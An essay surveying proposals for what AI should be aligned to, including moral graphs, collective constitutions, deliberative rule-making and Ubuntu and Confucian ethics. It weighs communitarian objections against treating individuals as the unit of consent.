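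A developer could then train a model by finding the top card for each point in a conversation and having people or another model rate possible replies by how well they follow that card. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet done this when they published the method, so their results cover only the graph, not how a model trained on it would behave.

### What 500 Americans thought of it

The researchers tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters carried at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The typical participant took 15 minutes, and 97% finished the interview with a values card. After the researchers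 merged duplicates, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the judgments about which values were wiser formed only one small loop.

About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, even if others had judged another value wiser. Three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. The process also scored higher on such questions than an online deliberation in which people submit short statements and vote on them.

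One result suggests that the graph can reflect experience that a vote would miss. The researchers found 60 conversations in which a participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", climbed to the top of the PageRank ranking as more people's judgments came in, even though no one had labelled these participants as experts. In a simple count of votes, it slipped slightly. This is a single case, though, and the value might have risen for other reasons.

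When participants were shown cards from other people's answers to the question they had answered themselves, they chose them 38.2% of the time. For cards from the other two questions, the rate was 38.3%. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that values carry over to new situations. It could also mean that many cards are broad enough to suit any delicate conversation, which would count against the claim that the cards give a model detailed guidance. The software had also selected cards that resembled the participant's own, which would tend to bring the two rates closer together.

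The stories are the weakest part of the design. A language model wrote them with instructions to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants then judged whether it was one. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. Researchers could test for this by writing equally persuasive stories in both directions and seeing whether participants still preferred the same direction.

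### Thick models and written principles

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the moral graph and role-based standards to institutions. They argue that an AI perfectly aligned with its operator can still do harm if the operator has bad incentives. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement for the recommender system, a number of daily users for the company, and quarterly revenue for the market. They want "thick models of value" at every level, representations that record why something matters and can distinguish a value from a craving, a fad or a slogan. Such a model might accept only criteria that people consider part of living well, as values cards do. It might also require a norm to come from a real community's practice, or a new value to improve on an old one in a way that people can explain.

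If a user wanted to live healthily, an assistant with such a model would find out whether she cares more about feeling lively and enjoying exercise than about getting the best possible blood test results. A moderating system would understand why members of a minority may use a slur among themselves even though its rules forbid it. Edelman and colleagues admit that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

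They also criticize the principles that developers publish for their models, citing constitutions and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. In constitutional AI, a variant of RLHF, a language model compares answers using a short list of such principles. The table shows how this differs from the other proposals.

| Target | What researchers or developers collect | From whom | How it guides a model |
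|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for a role | Judgments of how well an output meets a standard, and agreement on the standard | Raters, and ideally everyone affected | Training on the judgments |
| A group's norms | Approval, refusal and other reactions | The group in which the AI is acting | The model adjusts as it works |
| Moral graph | Values, and judgments of which is wiser in a context | A sample of the public | The top value for the context serves to rate replies |
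| Written principles | Statements of how a model should behave | The developer, sometimes with public input | A model uses the statements to compare replies |

Edelman and colleagues call the last approach "values-as-text" and complain that a principle doesn't explain how to apply it. Suppose a model is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could help him pass by answering, help him learn by refusing, or do some of both by explaining the ideas. If the developer then adds a principle about safety or honesty, nobody can predict how it will interact with the first. Public input doesn't necessarily make the principles clearer, since one public consultation produced "The AI should be fun".

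Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of a parent whose son hates taking Ritalin. They asked Claude 2.1, an earlier Anthropic model, to pick the most relevant principle from its constitution at each point in the conversation. One of its choices was to be "most supportive and encouraging of life, liberty, and personal security", which seems to give a parent little guidance. The values cards for the same conversation were more specific, but one of the researchers had played the parent, so the example is an illustration rather than a fair test.

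The criticism works best against short lists of principles. But a developer can also rank its principles, explain the reasons for them and work through difficult cases. Such a document would resemble law, which Edelman and colleagues exempt from their criticism because it has precedents and procedures for interpretation. Values cards also differ less from written principles than Edelman and colleagues suggest. A card is also text, and a language model has to decide what "opportunities to speak from the heart" means in a particular conversation. The graph adds a record of whose judgment determined each value's position, which lets an outsider check the result. Although a company's document may be wise and detailed, the people it affects can't trace it back to anything they said.

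### Separate bargainers and private interviews

A communitarian could object that each replacement for individual preferences still relies on isolated individuals at a later stage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to negotiate the standards for AI, and negotiation seems to begin with separate parties who already know what they want.

In the simplest models of bargaining, the result depends on what each party would have without a deal. Suppose a company and the residents of a street negotiate how late delivery robots may run, and a deal would be worth 10 units in total. If the company would have 6 without a deal and the residents 2, and they split the remaining 2 equally, the company gets 7 and the residents get 3. If the law instead let residents ban the robots at night, the company might have 1 without a deal and the residents 5. Splitting the remaining 4 equally would then give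 the company 3 and the residents 7. Both deals are voluntary and leave both parties better off than no deal, so we can't tell which is fair from the agreement alone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see this problem and say that fair agreement may require a fair starting position. They lean toward a stricter test, under which an AI's standards must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This test is less atomist than splitting a surplus, because people who exchange reasons can change what they want. But it needs a shared sense of what is reasonable, and Sandel argued against Rawls that such agreement depends on ties the parties already have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that "we had better make sure that a “we” exists" to endorse the standards.

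They also suggest that people who can't agree could each run their own AI, as long as it has little effect on others. Shared goods are a problem for this suggestion. If one singer's assistant declines a rehearsal, the other 39 singers barely notice, but if twenty assistants decline on the same Thursday, the rehearsal isn't worth attending, even though none of them did much harm alone. Edelman and colleagues mention a way of reasoning that would help: asking what would happen if everyone in the same position did the same. An assistant that reasoned this way would at least warn the singer about what her absences, together with others', might do to the choir.

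The moral graph is open to a similar objection, since the chatbot interviews people one at a time and they never answer one another. Separate interviews can still reveal a shared culture, and participants also judge values that came from others. But a participant who thinks another's value is a mistake can't ask him to defend it, and the case for changing her mind comes from a story that a machine wrote. In contrast, members of a choir who argue about how to treat newcomers may arrive at a value that none of them brought to the meeting, and they will know that they hold it jointly.

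The interview may also change what people are claiming. Klingefjord and colleagues contrast the rule "follow the word of the religious leader" with values that their participants expressed, such as helping someone find people with more wisdom and experience. The value is easier for others to accept, but it replaces an authority with an adviser. A believer who thinks God forbids abortion is making a claim about what is true, and she may feel that a card about what she pays attention to omits that claim. Edelman and colleagues compare their models to a grammar that leaves people free to say what they like, but the communitarian claim about authority seems hard to express in this grammar.

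Still, starting with individuals protects people whom a group might silence. An obedient wife can tell a chatbot in private what she would not say in front of her own family and her husband's. If a standard must be justifiable to each person, she also has a say that her community may not give her.

### When the role is new

Another weakness of norms is that people developed them for one another. Most towns let residents write to the council as often as they like. This works because writing a letter takes an evening, so the council can assume that someone who sends several cares about the matter. An assistant could send a thousand different letters in that time without breaking any rule. Even if it understood the rule's purpose, it might have no precedent for how many letters would be too many.

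Defenders of role-based standards can reply that, for some time, AI will mostly help people do existing jobs. Current laws and norms, or modest extensions of them, cover much of that work, and society can adjust the rest as it learns. Developers could introduce AI gradually into roles that people understand well. The AI could also point out gaps and conflicts in the rules and leave the changes to people. If the economy were suddenly automated, the worry would be much more serious, but learning and maximizing everyone's preferences would be harder still.

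This plan is reasonable if somebody can control the pace, but some new roles have already arrived without much planning. Wynn and colleagues begin their paper with AI agents that browse public forums for solutions posted by other agents, a job no person held before. Edelman and colleagues expect AI to act much faster than regulators can respond. They suggest that AI representatives could use moral graphs to work out what a population would accept and negotiate on its behalf in real time. That might prevent some harm, but a norm is a standard that people uphold through what they expect of one another and how they react. A rule that machines settled overnight would not be a norm in that sense until people knew about it and had a chance to object.

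## Can a community take the individual's place, and who speaks for it?

Of the five communitarian claims, the one about authority would change an AI's behavior the most. If a community's standards can outrank a member's wishes, an assistant should sometimes side with the community against its user. Suppose a choir's committee asks every singer's assistant to report members who skip rehearsals to stream concerts. To decide whether to comply, an assistant would need to know how much authority the choir has over its members and whether the committee speaks for the choir.

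Writers on AI often cite African and Confucian thought in support of the communitarian side. Both reject the idea of the isolated individual, but they differ from Sandel and Taylor, and from each other, on what others may demand of a person.

### A person through other people

Ubuntu is a southern African philosophy whose best-known saying, *umntu ngumntu ngabantu*, means that a person is a person through other people. Lamfiti and Koetsier explain in *Ubuntu* that relations with others are the foundation of personal identity, and that the community precedes the individual.

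Sabelo Mhlambi applied Ubuntu to AI in a 2020 paper. He writes in the abstract that the development of AI has depended on a Western view of personhood as rationality (The Living Library, *From Rationality to Relationality*). In Wright's summary, he proposes that how someone tries to bring out the relations between human beings marks her as a person (Wright, *Research summary*, 2020). He concludes that the harms of automated decision systems are in essence violations of this relational personhood (Berkman Klein Center, *From Rationality to Relationality*, 2020). On such a view, a welfare office whose software cuts off a woman's benefits without anyone speaking to her may wrong her even if the software has her income right.

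This differs from Sandel's position in two ways. Sandel thinks certain attachments make a person who she is, whether or not she lives up to them. In Ubuntu, being a person depends partly on how one treats others, so a choir's committee can fall short of the standard as easily as an absent singer can. Mhlambi is also concerned with people beyond any one community, whereas Sandel writes about loyalty to a particular family or republic. In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), Mhlambi accepts that seeking consensus will make AI development slow, and says developers should focus on "the dignity of all people affected by the AI being built".

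African philosophers disagree about how much authority a community has over its members. Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that the community comes first and that people become persons gradually, by taking on its obligations. Kwame Gyekye replied that this goes too far, because people can also evaluate their community's values and have rights that it must respect.

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane draws on Ubuntu and Black feminist thought in "Algorithmic Injustice" (2021). She wants designers to start from the people a system is most likely to harm, to try to understand patterns before predicting from them, and to expect ideas of fairness to keep changing. *Five views on the foundations of data science* summarizes her as arguing that looking for bias, correcting it and modeling the data as they stand are all choices that reflect values, and that designers should not make them alone. Her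 relational ethics gives little support to the authority claim. Unlike MacIntyre, who looks to a shared tradition for moral standards, she looks to people whom the existing order has treated badly, and some of them will have complaints about their own community.

### Roles and the duty to object

Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames, American scholars of Chinese philosophy, read Confucius as offering an ethics of roles. In *Against Individualism* (2015), Rosemont argues that people live their roles rather than merely play them. On his view, a woman is a daughter, a sister, a teacher and a neighbor, and has no self apart from these roles. Sandel says only that attachments *partly* make people who they are, and he allows them some distance from their history. The Confucian account also begins with particular relationships, such as parent and child, rather than with a community as a whole. On this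 account, if anyone has authority over the singer, her mother or her teacher does, and a majority vote of the choir would not obviously count.

Parental authority has limits in the Confucian classics. The *Analects* tells children to object gently when their parents are in the wrong, but to stay respectful if the parents don't listen. The *Classic of Filial Piety* goes further and says that a son who simply obeys his father's wrongful command is not being filial.

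Nearly everyone in a community can accept a duty without agreeing on how institutions should support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people in East Asian societies influenced by Confucianism widely believe children have a profound duty to care for elderly parents. Mainland China, Japan and Singapore require financial support by law, while Korea and Hong Kong rely more on tax breaks and housing benefits that make care at home easier. An AI assistant working for a daughter faces the same choice. It could move part of her salary to her mother's account without asking, or it could support the duty without overruling her, by finding her a cheaper train home and reminding her of the tax deduction.

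Dorothea Gädeke asks what relational approaches have in common if they include African, feminist and Chinese thought, and possibly Marxist and Christian thought. They share the idea that nobody becomes a person alone, but the accounts above differ on who may tell a person what to do.

### Pooling a thousand people's votes

A developer who wants an AI to follow a community's values must also find out what those values are. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried this with the American public. They recruited 1,002 adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and geography, leaving out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements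 they considered unsuitable, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275 statements.

Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups, A and B, according to how they had voted. Each statement s received a score for agreement across the groups:

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement that 95% of A and 50% of B support has 80% support overall, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own constitution for its Claude models, which put the cutoff at 0.723. Only the second statement would therefore be included.

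*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula does prevent the larger group from outvoting the smaller, but it protects only the groups that the software finds. Suppose 10% of the people in both groups belong to a religious minority. If they all reject a statement and everyone else accepts it, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and goes into the constitution.

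Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two documents shared about half their ideas, and the public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did about equally well on tests of language and math. The one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotypes. It also reflected Americans' political opinions two to three percentage points less well for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. That result makes sense if people want a chatbot to be impartial rather than share their politics. It shows why a survey of a community's opinions would be a poor guide to how it wants an AI to behave.

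The researchers call the voting platform, Polis, a tool for online deliberation, but they describe no discussion. As with the moral graph, participants judged one another's contributions without being able to question them, so the constitution is closer to a well-designed pooling of individual answers than to something a group worked out together. The researchers also selected each principle independently and left the model to handle conflicts between them. A deliberating group would probably have found those conflicts the hardest part of the work.

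### Letting people talk

For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had 44 Americans discuss sample conversations between users and a chatbot. An outside company recruited the participants: 12 women, 9 Latino participants, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. They met by video for 90 minutes in eight groups, each drawn from one of these categories. Participants rated 6 to 9 samples before the meeting, then discussed them with a moderator and rated them again. In one sample, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot tells him that his five years in industry mean he's "no longer considered underprivileged".

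Two of the researchers turned the participants' comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked whether the rules matched what people had said. About 21% of the rule classifications concerned impartiality, compared with none for Claude's published rules at the time. Some rules came from a single group, such as the Latino participants' rule against the phrase "illegal aliens". Human rights never came up, although Claude's rules mentioned them repeatedly. This doesn't show that the participants cared little about rights, because the researchers had chosen the samples to provoke discussion of offensive speech, and an hour and a half on that subject may not lead to topics such as freedom of thought.

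Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was not fully deliberative, because nobody asked the groups to reach agreement, and not fully participatory, because the participants did not propose the rules. A rule went into the set if either researcher had noted it, so it could come from one person's remark, which the rest of her group had neither accepted nor rejected. It's also doubtful that the groups were communities in the communitarian sense. The participants identified themselves by two letters to stay anonymous, and a dozen women picked by a recruiter to differ in age, income and home region share much less than the members of a choir.

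More recent work has tried to collect reasons as well as verdicts. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method for generating constitutions from the reasons and values that stakeholders give. Participants who compared these constitutions side by side with ones from an earlier method preferred the new ones on every measure, but they showed little preference for either method when they judged individual principles without knowing the rest of the document. People may therefore care about how principles fit together, which voting on each statement separately can't capture. The reasons still come from individuals, and the researchers call these constitutions candidates that stakeholders should discuss and ratify before anyone trains a model on them.

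*Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) proposes a workshop in which participants first keep a diary of occasions when an AI let them down. In small groups, they then negotiate which values were at stake and consider what users themselves could do about it. This is somewhat like how a small group such as a choir settles its own affairs, but it is hard to see how a developer would run it for a country.

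### Who speaks for a community?

A group that talks can still leave people out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how, in the 1990s, several Asian officials defended "Asian values" against Western criticism. Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew said Asians had little doubt that a society that puts its own interests before the individual's suited them better. Many people dismissed this as a way for governments to justify authoritarian rule while their own citizens were demanding democracy, and the encyclopedia says they were right in most cases. A developer who had asked officials in the region for their communities' values would have heard the officials' view, but not that of the members of those communities who were demanding democracy.

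Communitarian philosophers sometimes made the same mistake about societies other than their own. Walzer used the Indian caste system as an example of a society that may be just by its own standards, though many Indian thinkers regard caste as a legacy India should work to overcome. The encyclopedia also cites the political theorist Elizabeth Frazer, who argued that people have often used the word "community" to justify hierarchy and to make conflict look illegitimate.

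Feminists developed this criticism furthest. In "Feminism and Modern Friendship" (1989), the American philosopher Marilyn Friedman agreed with communitarians that social relations form the self. But she objected that they modeled community on families, neighborhoods and nations and said little about how these have excluded and exploited women. People find themselves in such communities without choosing them, but they can also join others, such as circles of friends and trade unions, where they may come to question what the first ones taught them. If Friedman is right, an AI that identified a woman's community by her birthplace or religion would overlook the community that helps her think for herself.

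The political theorist Susan Moller Okin applied a similar argument to minority cultures in "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" (1997). Many cultures' most important rules concern marriage, divorce, children and inheritance, which affect women's lives more than men's. Giving such a culture special rights may strengthen its leaders, usually older men, against the women in it. Political theorists call people in this position "minorities within minorities". Okin wanted women, especially younger women, to take part in any negotiation over a group's rights. Some critics answered that she misread minority cultures' religions and portrayed the women in those cultures as victims with no views of their own, but the second objection is also a reason to ask the women directly.

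Recording a tradition can make matters worse by turning one side of an argument into the official custom. In *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985), the historian Martin Chanock argued that the "customary law" of colonial Malawi and Zambia was largely a product of colonial rule. Chiefs and older men told British officials that custom gave them control over women and the young, and the courts enforced their version.

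A language model could quickly entrench one version of a community's tradition. Suppose a young woman asks a chatbot what her tradition requires of a wife, and it gives the answer that appears most often in its training text. She follows the advice and repeats it online, and the next model learns from what she wrote. Her aunts have disputed that answer for twenty years, but in their kitchens, where no company collects data. Each model would report the written record accurately, but that record would increasingly repeat the answers of earlier models.

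### How a tradition learns that it is wrong

MacIntyre would say this misunderstands what a tradition is. In *After Virtue* he calls a living tradition "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", partly about the goods that give the tradition its point. On this view, a community that only repeats its inherited answers has a dying tradition. His 1977 essay on what he called epistemological crises and his book *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) explain how such arguments make progress.

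Members of a tradition ordinarily find faults in its beliefs and repair them. In a crisis, the tradition fails by its own standards. Its methods stop solving the problems its members consider important, and attempts to repair it expose further contradictions. MacIntyre says a way out requires new ideas that solve the problems, explain why the tradition couldn't solve them before, and preserve enough of its central beliefs for it to remain the same tradition. His example is Thomas Aquinas, who combined Aristotle's philosophy with Augustine's theology when many Christians thought the two were incompatible.

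Sometimes a tradition's members can't find such ideas. They may then discover that a rival tradition explains their failure better than their own does, and they can admit this by their own standards. To see it, some of them must understand the rival from the inside, as people know a second language they speak like a first. MacIntyre therefore isn't a relativist. He thinks one tradition can prove rationally superior to another, even though there is no neutral standard outside all traditions.

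According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one communitarian argument for democratic rights in Singapore is that they strengthen people's ties to their families and nation. This is a modest example of criticism from within, because it uses officials' own professed values to criticize their politics.

In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), Okin objected that the traditions MacIntyre admires mostly excluded women from the arguments that shaped them. A tradition enters a crisis only when its members notice that it is failing, so if the people it fails have no say, it can go on for centuries without a crisis.

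An AI that left room for this kind of learning would have to preserve the argument as well as its current result. If asked what a tradition requires of a wife, it would give the main answers, say who holds them and why, and mention which have gained support. It could also explain a rival tradition in terms that its members accept. Language models may be good at this because they are trained on texts from many traditions, but they could also repeat the mistake of describing Japanese villagers as bargaining. People on each side of a dispute could test the model by checking its account of their own position. The model should also avoid declaring a winner, because millions of people might then treat the argument as settled.

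*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for keeping disagreement in a written constitution, using Denmark as an example. A committee marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. Drafters deliberately leave the question in an underdetermined provision open until someone applies it. A contested provision has a main wording and one or more minority wordings with equal standing, along with a record of who proposed each and why. The same people draft all of them because the minority's text might otherwise be worse written. The committee reviews contested provisions regularly and can make a minority wording the main one. An auditor can see whether the same group keeps ending up in the minority.

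This would have helped the aunts somewhat. Anyone who requests contested status must show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, that it is about values and not facts, and that it belongs to a constituency "rather than to individuals". The last condition keeps one stubborn citizen from marking every page as contested. But it also excludes a woman who disagrees with her community and doesn't know that others do too, a situation that is common where dissent is dangerous.

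Beltoft and colleagues tested the procedure only in simulation. A thousand simulated citizens, some acting in bad faith, proposed provisions, and a committee of 50 voted on them. Half of the committee's seats went to AI developers, whom the researchers assumed to be honest, and the rest to randomly chosen citizens. When bad-faith citizens tried to insert harmful provisions, the process stayed reliable until they made up 55% of the population. At that level, only about 14 of the 50 committee members would be acting in bad faith, so the result depends heavily on the honest developers. When bad-faith citizens made up at least three quarters of the population and used a mixture of tactics, a committee with 75% developer seats kept out nearly all harmful provisions, while committees with 25% or none let them fill the constitution.

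The researchers admit that giving developers so many seats leaves citizens with less real power. The simulation also fixed in advance whether each provision was harmful, and honest members usually voted correctly. In real disputes over tradition, sincere people disagree about which provisions are harmful, and the simulation couldn't test how a committee would handle that disagreement.

### A floor beneath local values

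Some researchers would limit what communities can decide. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that people's preferences can damage their society even when they are coherent and locally legitimate. Its main example is *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get jobs and services in parts of the Middle East and North Africa. In a 2019 survey, 54% of Lebanese citizens had used connections to obtain public services. When officials favor their friends, everyone has a reason to seek connections, and the more people do so, the harder it is for anyone to stop. An AI that adapted to local hiring customs would help keep the system going. Kazeev and Phan add that rich countries have the same problem, and cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans said that bribery or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

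Some of this evidence shows only what people think is common. A Lebanese mother who calls a cousin at the ministry may hate having to do it. Her reluctance would fit Kazeev and Phan's account of *wasta* as a rational response to bad institutions, but it would make *wasta* a weaker example of people wanting the wrong thing.

They propose minimum standards that no community may lower. An AI should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Communities can differ beyond that, and an AI should adapt its language and manners to local custom, and its advice to real differences in values, such as how much families rely on one another in old age. But it shouldn't accept "bribery is fine here" as a reason to help with a bribe.

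An obvious objection is that the floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defense of it comes from within some tradition, but they reply that each part of the floor is judged by a standard other than a population's preferences. For example, a claim's accuracy depends on reality, and the competence of advice depends on outcomes. This is a good defense of accuracy, but it works less well for the rule of law, because the dispute is over whether to value predictable rules above loyalty to relatives.

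The floor may also be too low to protect the people Okin worried about. Kazeev and Phan report that about 30% of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and that it remains lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate AI would tell a father about the evidence of harm. If he accepts the evidence and still puts obedience first, he has made no factual error and, in those jurisdictions, broken no law. Kazeev and Phan clearly don't want an AI to help him, and they say safety limits on lawful but harmful requests would remain. But then those limits, rather than the floor, protect the child, and they need a separate justification.

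Taylor has suggested where shared minimum standards might come from. In a 1999 essay discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines representatives of different traditions agreeing on human rights while disagreeing about why they are right. A Buddhist and a liberal might both forbid torture, for different reasons. The encyclopedia notes that such agreement tends to be abstract. People who agree to ban cruel punishment may still disagree about whether amputating a thief's hand is cruel. Even so, few people anywhere publicly defend slavery, torture or genocide, and minimum standards that included protections for persons would not have to rest on one culture's philosophy.

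### Why the individual should keep the last word

A good case for treating individuals as the unit of consent and protection can accept nearly everything communitarians say about how people become who they are, because it depends on what happens when an assistant answers to the wrong party. If the assistant answers to a choir singer who trusts her choir's judgment more than her own, she can live as communally as she likes by telling it to follow the choir's committee, and she can change her mind later. But if it answers to the committee and the committee treats her badly, she can't tell it to stop, and the arrangement gives her no way out.

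Someone who believes in communal authority loses something under the first arrangement. She can still obey her elders, but the assistant won't make her, because it treats their authority as something she can withdraw.

Overlapping communities strengthen the case. The singer may also belong to a family, a church and a union, and all her groups may want her on the same day. None has authority over the others, and she may be the only person who belongs to all of them. Harm also falls unevenly within a group. A village can prosper by most measures while some of its wives are miserable, and an AI that tracked only the village's overall welfare could miss them.

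Individual consent also has limits. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) explains that writers on Ubuntu criticize the idea that each person can simply decide what happens to her data, because data about one person affects others. If the singer sends her DNA to a testing company, she also reveals something about her brother. But the person who lacks protection here is the brother, who is another individual. A rule that all users adopt together might protect him better than a consent form, and he should have a say in that rule.

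Consent can also result from pressure or adaptive preferences. An obedient wife might agree, with her husband in the room, to let his family track her phone. Her assistant should therefore ask her again in private and make it easy for her to withdraw her consent, and some protections should hold even if she agrees to give them up. These safeguards limit what her recorded consent can authorize, but for her sake, and they give her family no new power over her.

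Treating individuals as the unit also doesn't give each of them a veto over everything. A choir of forty could not practically choose a program if every singer had to consent. The program is the choir's decision, and a fair vote is enough to settle it. But reading a singer's private messages or viewing history is something done to her, and it requires her own agreement. The assistants should therefore refuse the committee's request to report who has been streaming, and tell the singers that the committee asked. The committee can still take attendance at the door, and it can drop people who miss too many rehearsals under rules they knew when they joined.
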